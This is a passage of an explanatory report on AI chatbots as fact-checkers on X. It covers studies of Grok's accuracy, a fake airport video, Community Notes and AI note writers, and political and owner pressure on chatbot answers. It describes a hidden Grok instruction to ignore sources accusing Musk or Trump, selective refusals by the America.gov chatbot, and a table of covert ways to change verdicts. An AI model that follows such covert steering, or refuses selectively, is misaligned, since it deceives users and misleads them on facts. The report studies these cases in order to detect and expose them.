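The largest count comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?* They gathered English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, which also answers on X, between February and September 2025. Their total has changed from one version of the paper to the next. The version of February 2026 had 1,671,841 requests. The latest, from September 2026, has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and a total of 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*

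In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6 per cent of requests to the two chatbots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) puts the share at 17.8 per cent in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. That study included every language and used an AI model to sort the requests by purpose, so the two shares do not measure quite the same thing. Either way, people mostly ask Grok for something else, such as general information, an opinion or a joke.

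Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8 per cent of the users in their sample had asked Grok only once, although a random sample will miss some of a user's other questions. Most answers reached small audiences, so a wrong one usually misleads only the person who asked and a few others, unless people copy it into a larger argument, as they did under Bernie Sanders's post about Gaza.

In the February version, Renault and colleagues report that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. One company's political bias probably doesn't explain this difference in ratings, since it appeared in two rival products and in earlier work with professional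 fact-checkers. But users chose which posts to question, so the ratings don't measure how accurate either party's posts are in general.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that both chatbots had already answered. In the latest version, which covers 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for the fact-checkers with each other.

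Some of the disagreements must be the fact-checkers' own errors, so 42 per cent is not Grok's error rate. The raters had three labels (true, false and uncertain). Suppose that every post has one correct label, that each fact-checker finds it independently, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be either of the other two labels. Fact-checkers who were right 75 per cent of the time would then agree with each other on about 59 per cent of posts, and a chatbot that was right 73 per cent of the time would agree with them on about 58 per cent. The true accuracy rates could be quite different, because fact-checkers may share mistakes and some posts have no single correct label. Still, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

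The earlier version, which covered only 100 posts, was less favourable. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, against 64 per cent among the fact-checkers themselves. Renault and colleagues called that gap significant, but adding 88 posts nearly closed it, so neither version's figures deserve much weight. In the February version, the Grok models available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the chatbot on X did, so a test of one may not apply to the other. Grok's developer can also change its instructions or replace the model between studies.

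Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. They gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated, and for 13.6 per cent one answered true and the other false.

### Why the averages do not cover disputed footage

Wack and Warren studied a later period, January and February 2026. They took a 10 per cent random sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 queries and implies about 8,000 such questions a day. They set aside posts that had disappeared and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these and judged 51.4 per cent of them true.

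Wack and Warren checked those verdicts by asking Perplexity, rather than professionals, to judge the posts behind 600 of the queries. Among the posts it could settle, Perplexity agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. Wack and Warren warn that the two models may make the same mistakes. A bigger problem for disputed footage is that Perplexity did not see the pictures or videos. It received only each post's text, author and date, with a note saying that a picture or video was attached.

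That was reasonable for most of the sample. Nearly 90 per cent of the queries Grok answered were about whether a stated claim was true, and 4.6 per cent were about quotations. Only 5 per cent, roughly 1,500 queries, were about whether an image or video was authentic. The real share may be higher, because an AI model classified the queries, and a person who asks "is this true?" under a captioned video could mean the caption or the footage.

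With so few questions about footage, a chatbot can do very badly on them and still have a good average. If footage made up 5 per cent of questions, and Grok were right about 30 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 77.5 per cent. Few people would notice the difference from 80 per cent. The comparison with professional fact-checkers has the same problem. If 5 per cent of those 188 posts were about whether a picture was real, there would be about nine of them, too few to measure Grok's accuracy on such posts.

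The mix of questions also changes when a war starts. Wack and Warren's sample ended on 28 February, the day the US-Israeli attack on Iran began, so its average from a quiet month is a poor guide to what people ask Grok during a war. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, draws on about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the earlier war, from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half were about verification, including fake videos, old footage and unconfirmed claims.

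A user could make up for some of this by checking Grok's sources, but in Wack and Warren's sample only 30.4 per cent of the answers named a source or provided a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave only a verdict. Vague references are nearly useless for checking a photograph, because the user needs the original picture and the name of whoever took it. They do little harm when the question is who won an election, which the user can look up.

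### One airport video and 312 answers

DFRLab's best example is an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which X users shared as Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport after Iran fired missiles at Israel. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users then tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

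Grok's answers contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 per cent said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile that had hit Ben Gurion in May. Grok also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only writing in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

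So most people who asked Grok did not get the wrong confirmation. But if its answers were independent, anyone who wanted a wrong confirmation to post had about a two in three chance of getting one within three tries. If that failed, they could have copied one from Grok's public replies to other people.

The note made Grok much more accurate. The earliest screenshot of the note that DFRLab found is from 2.39 pm, and Grok was citing the note a minute later. Grok went on to use it as evidence 67 times, although it still sometimes called the video real. Grok improved because other people had checked the video and published the result where Grok could find it.

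Grok described another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as apparently real, citing accurate reports about the fighting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Iran had attacked, but Grok treated evidence of the attack as evidence that the video was real.

Grok could also consistently decline to judge a claim. One post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's answers, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim. It may have helped that there was no video to describe.

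DFRLab chose these examples because they were striking, and the model behind Grok has changed since. The study gives no error rate for war footage in general. It shows that the answer a user got from Grok could depend on luck, which an average accuracy figure does not show.

### Whether politics changes trust in the verdict

A correct verdict helps only if people believe it. The February version of Renault and colleagues' paper includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing fact-checks by AI models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

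The difference could come from what Grok says or from what people think of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots without Grok's name, building two on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-leaning principles, while the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. In two experiments with 705 Americans, participants rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each, and rated them again. Everyone used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second, where 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

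The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A chatbot's perceived politics mattered little, and people changed their minds even when they thought it was on the other side. The exception came in the first experiment, when a chatbot correctly rated as true a headline that was politically uncomfortable for the participant. This raised trust in the headline less if the chatbot seemed politically distant than if it seemed moderate. An experiment on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) is consistent with the overall finding, as fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with misinformation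 most when they came from AI.

People also believed the chatbots' wrong answers. An incorrect "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. An incorrect "true" verdict had a weaker effect on false headlines. If people respond to footage in the same way, calling genuine footage fake is the more damaging error, and it is also the one that would help a politician disown a real video. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too.

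The chatbots in these experiments judged headlines, though, not videos, and labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of the headlines correctly. Each participant also gave both ratings within about 20 minutes, and may have changed the second because a chatbot had just told them the answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react in the moment than of what they believe a week later. Together with the Renault experiment, they suggest that a chatbot's name may divide people more than a political slant in its answers does.

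### How Community Notes picks a note

The note that corrected Grok about the airport came from a system that handles partisan distrust differently. Volunteers propose notes on X posts and rate each other's proposals as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Even with a majority of helpful ratings, a note still needs approval from people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes the method, which its designers call bridging. In its basic form, the software predicts each rating as m + r + h + v × s, where m is the average of all ratings, r is how generous this rater usually is, h is the note's helpfulness, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The software infers each rater's viewpoint from how they have rated other notes, and the results match left and right fairly closely. It finds the values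 that best reproduce the real ratings, and displays a note if h is high enough.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If ninety people on the left find a note helpful and ten on the right do not, the note has 90 per cent approval, but a slant of −0.5 accounts for every rating, so its h is zero. If another note gets 80 per cent approval from each side, slant explains none of that approval, so its h is 0.3 and it ranks above the more popular note. The real system also pulls h towards zero when a note has few ratings, and in practice a note needs at least ten.

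This rule protects against one party voting its own notes through, but it doesn't test whether a note is true. It can't catch a mistake that both sides make. The note on Ro Khanna's football photo was probably such a mistake, since misreading a watermark has nothing to do with political leaning. Some correct notes on political footage are also likely to fail, because when one side wants a video to be fake, too few of its raters may support the note.

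Notes are also slow. Historically, they have appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). This delay was one reason to let AI write them.

### AI-written notes under the same rule

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, though human volunteers still rate all the notes. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether each post needed a note. It declined to write one for 29 per cent of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 7 per cent because there was too little evidence. It wrote notes for the rest.

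The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and humans wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 people rated the notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters gave them a similar advantage. Right-leaning raters scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher. Raters credited the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language more often than the human notes.

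Even so, X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, against 18 per cent of the human notes. Li and Bakker think timing explains this. Their AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

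On posts about AI-generated content, however, the AI notes had little or no advantage over human ones. The AI writer had no access to reverse image search or SynthID, which such posts call for. It also tended to correct jokes. The AI was better at sourcing and tone, but there is no sign that raters found its notes more accurate. Among raters who criticised a note, 23 per cent called it incorrect when a human had written it, and 24 per cent when the AI had.

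X now has its own AI writer, which works on a far larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this writer produced 52 per cent of the notes X displayed in June 2026. AI writers of all kinds have helped raise the number of displayed notes by 86 per cent since September 2025. No human had proposed a note for 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note.

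The company's writer makes one check that Li and Bakker's paper did not describe. If a note claims that a picture comes from another place or time, a Grok-based filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources, and the source must contain exactly the same picture. This is close to what a human verifier does with a search result, and it would have stopped Grok from matching a girl in Gaza with a similar girl in Iraq. It cannot help when the picture has no earlier copy.

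Miller and colleagues measured how often raters approved the notes, not how often the notes were accurate. One of the two models that write the notes was specially trained on what raters had previously found helpful. A model trained that way should learn to cite sources and avoid insults, since raters like both, but it may also learn to repeat whatever both sides already believe. The paper cites earlier work that found 97 per cent of a set of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but Covid vaccines, unlike a two-hour-old video, have a large scientific literature.

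Grok and Community Notes also draw on each other. Grok cited a note about the airport video, a Grok model writes about half of the notes that X displays, and Li and Bakker found that 2.6 per cent of the human-written notes in their trial linked to Grok. When Grok and a note agree, the two may therefore not be independent.

### The case for asking Grok

For most disputed posts, the realistic alternative to Grok is no answer. Wack and Warren checked Community Notes for the 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. Volunteers had proposed a note for 15.6 per cent of them, and X was displaying one on 3.3 per cent. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. An expert panel could have looked at only a handful of these posts.

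Grok's record is also unusually open to inspection. Anyone can collect its replies on X and compare them, as DFRLab did with the airport video, whereas only the user sees a chatbot's answers in a private window. A company would therefore have trouble hiding a period of bad answers. Indicator, which keeps a public tracker of the posts people most often ask Grok about, judges that its assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news or conflict imagery.

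The best argument for using Grok as an everyday fact-checker is that it can tell people that something is true. Community Notes cannot do this under the post itself. Volunteers can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays them, however helpful raters find them. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm things either. Across 39 organisations, only 8 per cent of verdicts were "true".

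This matters a great deal for genuine footage that someone calls fake. Volunteers could not have added a Community Note to Netanyahu's café video saying that it was authentic. They could only have corrected the posts calling it fake, one at a time. A chatbot can tell each person who doubts a real video that it is authentic, and the experiments by He and colleagues suggest that many would believe the chatbot. But Grok told people that the café video was a deepfake. The ability to confirm true posts is useful only if the chatbot recognises them, and none of the large studies measures how often Grok does that with disputed footage.

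A Community Note appears under the post for everyone, while Grok's reply appears under one person's question, so thirty Grok replies may have fewer readers than one note. Miller and colleagues cite research that found reposts dropped by 46 per cent after a note appeared. There is no comparable figure for Grok's replies.

Much of what Grok gets right also comes from human work. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had trouble matching PolitiFact's ratings on their own and did better when the researchers supplied selected evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example from the war with Iran. Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day, when the war began, and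 214 times the day after that. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Many of these replies were about the school in Minab. Factnameh had traced videos and pictures to the school, while other users claimed they came from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

ASL19 publishes Factnameh's work and picked replies that cited it, so its examples cannot show how often Grok was right overall. For hours, Grok's replies supported the people who said the picture that RTVE used came from Kabul. Still, a small newsroom that published 92 reports in those weeks could hardly have answered hundreds of strangers in 17 languages. Relaying the newsroom's findings to them was the most useful thing Grok did in the war, and it was possible only because the newsroom had already done the checking.

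Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok launched on X, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed. AI writers have since more than made up for any shortfall in displayed notes, but they have not replaced the volunteers who rate notes.

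Fact-checkers can make their findings easier for chatbots to use, for example by adding ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that lets software identify the claim an article checks and the verdict. Some instead block the programs that AI companies use to read websites, perhaps without meaning to. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs and another 22.6 per cent did not know whether they did.

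## Political and commercial pressure on what chatbots say

Factnameh could publish its findings where Grok would find them, but it could not control how Grok's developer instructed the chatbot to use them. Developers write standing instructions for their chatbots, and customers who build services on a chatbot can add their own. Owners, ministers and large buyers may want to influence those instructions.

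A recent example is America.gov, a US government website that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026. Its chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok and draws on official federal sources. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, reported that Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. Within hours, the chatbot was contradicting Trump in reported tests of factual claims, such as who won an election. The tests did not cover pictures or videos, but anyone who can change a chatbot's answer about an election can use the same methods to change its answer about whether a video is real.

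### What America.gov answered

| Subject | Trump's position | Answer on 29 September | Answers on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 election | He won | Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Refused some users, told others Biden won |
| Inflation under Biden | The worst in US history | Untrue | Refused in one test, "No" in another |
| Barack Obama's birthplace | For years promoted the claim that Obama was born abroad | Hawaii | A refusal in the morning, Hawaii by the afternoon |
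| A third term | Has often suggested seeking one | The constitution bars a third election | Not reported |
| Climate change | A "hoax" | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions | Not reported |

ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an AP report, describes the chatbot's answers changing while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When AP's reporters asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Katz's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (2026) reported the refusal about 2020 that afternoon.

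Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, asked the White House about the contradictions. An unnamed official told him the site would "continue to be updated" with the most accurate federal information, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official added that the president and his administration had "been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election." The next day Dale wrote that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot so it no longer corrected Trump. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays his examples, including one in which the chatbot refused to answer the question about inflation.

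AFP got partly different results that day. Its report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), also found that the chatbot had stopped answering a question about fraud in 2020. But when AFP asked whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, the chatbot still answered "No" and cited official price data. Dale had asked a slightly different question, whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, so both accounts may be accurate.

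*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) gives the most detailed account. At about 9.15 am on 30 September, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. A colleague in Florida got different responses when he asked "Who won the 2020 election?" and when he asked what federal sources said about the winner. By the time Lotz published her article that afternoon, she was getting much the same answers as on launch day, so the chatbot had not simply stopped contradicting the president.

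### Who changed the answers?

Reporters documented that the chatbot's answers varied and that the White House promised updates, but not that anyone ordered it to stop answering. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) carries the same AP report under a Fortune headline claiming that the White House "made the chatbot stop answering", but nothing in the text supports this. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings.

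David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, offered Lotz several harmless explanations. An election question might be close to the model's limit for political content, so chance determines whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. The site may store an answer for up to two hours and give it to later users. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the chatbot's restrictions might also be steering answers towards what Trump or his party wants. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, did not immediately answer questions about those restrictions. The chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

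Chance alone doesn't explain the order of events very well. AP, Axios, CNN and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, all got an answer about 2020 on the first day. If the chatbot had been refusing half the time from the start, the probability of four answers in a row would have been one in 16. However, the site might have stored one answer and served it to all four, which would make them a single observation.

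The wording of the refusals is somewhat better evidence. The chatbot told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", and told AFP that it did not analyse past elections. A vague rule against discussing politics could have produced both replies, but they are more likely if somebody had added a mention of elections to the chatbot's instructions. That person could have been a White House aide protecting Trump, or an engineer who wanted to keep a site about passports and benefits out of arguments. Neither possibility explains why the chatbot went back to its original answers on Wednesday afternoon.

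Schiff posted the chatbot's answer about Biden and commented that someone in the administration had finally given a straight answer. He had a stake in the matter and was quoting his opponent's chatbot, much as Ñáñez had quoted an American company's chatbot against Washington. But readers could easily check Schiff's claim against certified election results.

### The order on "woke AI"

The US government had already set terms for the chatbots it buys. Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if developers built them in line with two principles.

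The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

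Truth-seeking is a good rule for authenticity disputes. Under this rule, Grok should have expressed uncertainty about the café video in the first hours instead of being "100% sure". A chatbot should also answer when asked who won an election. America.gov's refusals were not false, but they left people without a fact that is in the government's own records.

The order relies on contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) dated 11 December, explains how to apply the order. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed than Trump's. The memo requires agencies to give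 staff a way to report answers that break the principles, and to ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of how they trained and tested the model.

An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, the outputs its filters block, and the results of any tests for political bias. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with state or foreign regulations. A company could therefore have to disclose a change it made for Missouri or India, but this item doesn't cover changes made for the US federal government. The memo suggests that chatbots serving the public may need this fuller documentation, and says agencies should keep similar records for models they develop themselves. If such records exist for America.gov, they might show who changed what on 29 September.

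The main weakness is that nobody independent decides what counts as truthful or neutral. Lawfare called the principles good aims but hard to enforce, because a model's answers vary by chance and it has no built-in way to tell what is factual. Government Executive (2025) reported that some experts worried about agencies excluding models over their outputs. Suppose a company's chatbot told users, correctly, that Reuters had verified pictures of the Iranian boats that Trump called AI-generated. An official who believed Trump could report this as bias. The order doesn't require the company to give in, but refusing would mean arguing with a government customer.

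Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others criticised parts of a draft contract clause in August 2026, including the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its rule on 1 October, two days after the America.gov launch (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon has also told its buyers to apply the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

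The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. At the signing, however, Trump encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that sells one model to everyone may also find it cheaper to adjust that model for all its users than to maintain a separate government version. The government's terms would then affect people who never agreed to them, although no public evidence shows a company doing this.

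### Official demands in Missouri and India

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test by a conservative website. The site had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey said the companies might be violating Missouri law by deceiving consumers, and demanded internal records about how they suppress or down-rank material.

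Bailey treated the ranking as a question of fact, but people who agree on everything a president did can still rank him differently. His letter to Microsoft was especially weak because the company's chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Declining to answer may therefore not protect a company from an official who dislikes chatbots' answers.

India's government had gone further in February 2024. An X user posted Gemini's answer to whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist. Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies that way, but was more guarded about Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, responded on X that the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political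 topics.

On 1 March, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after an outcry from start-ups, it replaced the advisory with one that required warning labels instead of permission. Between the two advisories, Google announced that Gemini would restrict questions about elections in India.

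Google had announced a similar policy for the United States the previous December and was extending it to other countries with elections, so the minister did not necessarily cause this restriction. The documented effect of his complaint is that Google changed how Gemini handled the question about Modi, soon after he suggested that the answer was illegal. He also had a reasonable complaint about consistency, because Gemini's answers seemed more careful about an American politician than about an Indian one. A company could resolve that by answering both questions with the same care or by refusing both, and refusing is safer for the company when one of the politicians has power over it.

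### A line in Grok's instructions

An owner or employee can influence what a chatbot says even when no government has sent a letter or passed a law. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and found, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI, which made Grok, and was working for Trump's administration at the time.

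Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without approval, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. Outsiders can't check who asked for the change or why. But even if Babuschkin's account is accurate, one employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot would read about its owner.

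In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's instructions and review changes more strictly. Adam Berry could therefore read those instructions when he looked for the cause of Grok's mistakes about Gaza. Musk has also intervened openly. In June 2025 he called a Grok answer about right-wing political violence false and wrote that he was working on it.

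The February instruction didn't mention pictures, but it could have affected a chatbot's verdict on whether one was real. When Trump said that the Iranian boats did not exist, the best evidence against him came from news reports that also said he was wrong. A chatbot that had to ignore sources accusing him of misinformation might have discarded those reports and kept his denial. It would then have told users, with seeming sincerity, that it had found no confirmation of the boats.

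### How someone can change a verdict

Suppose the transport ministry in the bridge example wanted a chatbot to cast doubt on the genuine photograph of the collapse. It could ask the developer for any of four changes.

| Change | What the chatbot does | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Follows a standing order to treat the collapse as unconfirmed | The order itself, if the developer publishes it or the chatbot reveals it |
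| Source list | Searches the web without the newspaper that interviewed the photographer | That newspaper disappears from its citations |
| Topic block | Refuses any question about the bridge | Similar refusals for many wordings of the question |
| Training | Gives the ministry's statements more weight than witnesses' accounts | Different answers, usually from a new version |

System instructions are text that the developer places before the user's question, so anyone with access can change them in minutes. They sometimes leak, as Grok's did, because the model may repeat them, though America.gov's chatbot refused to reveal its own. Publishing them is better than waiting for a leak, but readers must still trust that the chatbot uses the published text.

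A list restricting which sources a chatbot can use is harder to see. In an experiment, He and colleagues used one to limit a chatbot to left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. A user could detect such a list by noting which outlets a chatbot cites over hundreds of answers, but most of Grok's fact-checks name no source. Removing one outlet could determine the chatbot's verdict on a disputed photograph if that outlet has the original file.

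A topic block can be a separate program that checks the question or the answer. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, users saw it begin answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete them and suggest talking about something else. This showed that a filter was acting after the model had started writing. DeepSeek had released the model, so Wired's reporters could also run it outside the company's app. There the deletions stopped, but some answers still followed the Chinese government's line, which suggested that training had shaped them too.

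Training changes the model's internal numbers, usually by rewarding some example answers over others. If trainers consistently prefer answers that defer to official statements, the model may defer even on subjects that none of the examples covered. The model then contains no written instruction to defer that someone could leak. Outsiders can directly compare versions of a model they can download, but with Gemini or Grok they can usually compare only the answers.

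Such comparisons need more than one question a day. If a chatbot randomly refused half the time, a tester who asked once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday would get an answer and then a refusal a quarter of the time, even if the system hadn't changed. If the tester asked 20 times each day, the chance of 20 answers followed by 20 refusals would be less than one in a trillion. With America.gov, the tester would have to space the questions more than two hours apart, or the site might return a stored answer. Asking who won in 2016 would also help. Refusing only the question about 2020 would suggest a targeted block, while refusing both would fit a general rule about elections. OMB's memo mentions a similar method, testing pairs of political questions for bias.

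Verdicts on breaking news are harder to test, because the evidence changes too. Grok's verdicts on the fake airport video improved because it found the Community Note, but someone who saw only the verdicts might have suspected a secret instruction. An auditor would need to save the pages the chatbot found as well as its answers. Even when the answers clearly change, an auditor would usually need the company's records or a witness to find out who asked for the change.

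### The case for government and owner influence

Some political complaints about AI are correct. The first example in Trump's order is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. This matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google admitted the mistake and paused the feature that month. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, three American political scientists, found in a 2025 survey that both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in many chatbots' answers to political questions. A perceived slant doesn't prove an answer false, but a company that employs mostly like-minded people may not notice its own bias until an outsider complains.

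A buyer also has a right to set terms for its chatbot. Most people wouldn't expect a tax office's chatbot to discuss the last election, and a rule against political subjects could be sensible if it applied equally to every party. That defence of America.gov would be stronger if the government published the rule and the chatbot had followed it from the start, and weaker if the chatbot refused only when an accurate answer embarrassed Trump. AFP's test on inflation is some evidence against such selective refusals, since the chatbot was still contradicting Trump a day after the launch.

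Elected governments are accountable to voters, who can remove a president or an attorney general but not the AI company employee who edits a chatbot's instructions. Owners may also be right to step in. If Musk had ordered Grok to stop calling the café video a deepfake on 15 March, he would have been correcting an error, and few people would have objected if he had explained why.

These arguments support some kinds of influence better than others. Disclosure requirements, such as those in OMB's memo, help users and rival parties check an answer whoever is in office. A contract for a government website affects people who know they are using one. Bailey and Chandrasekhar, by contrast, threatened legal action over answers that companies give to everybody, and Bailey's complaint was about an opinion. The February instruction to Grok was even worse in one respect, because it excluded accusations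 against two men whether or not they were true.

### Pressure over a verdict on a picture

There appears to be no documented case of a government, politician or owner making an AI company change its chatbot's verdict on a disputed photograph or video. The cases from Washington, Missouri, India and xAI all concern text. The order's complaint about popes and Vikings is about pictures a model drew, not how it judged someone else's photograph. Trump and the FCC chairman threatened news organisations during the Iran war but did not direct those threats at chatbots.

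Gemini's conflicting answers about the doctored White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong may be the closest case to political pressure on a chatbot. The White House had an interest in the answers, but a technical fault could also explain them, and nobody has produced a message, instruction or witness pointing to pressure.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such pressure doesn't happen, since a private phone call leaves little for reporters to find. Politicians may also have had little need for it so far, because they can keep asking chatbots and publish only the answer that suits them. That works less well as chatbots become more accurate and consistent, and officials who can't get a favourable answer would have more reason to ask the company for one.

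## Neutrality, evidence and the right to give a verdict

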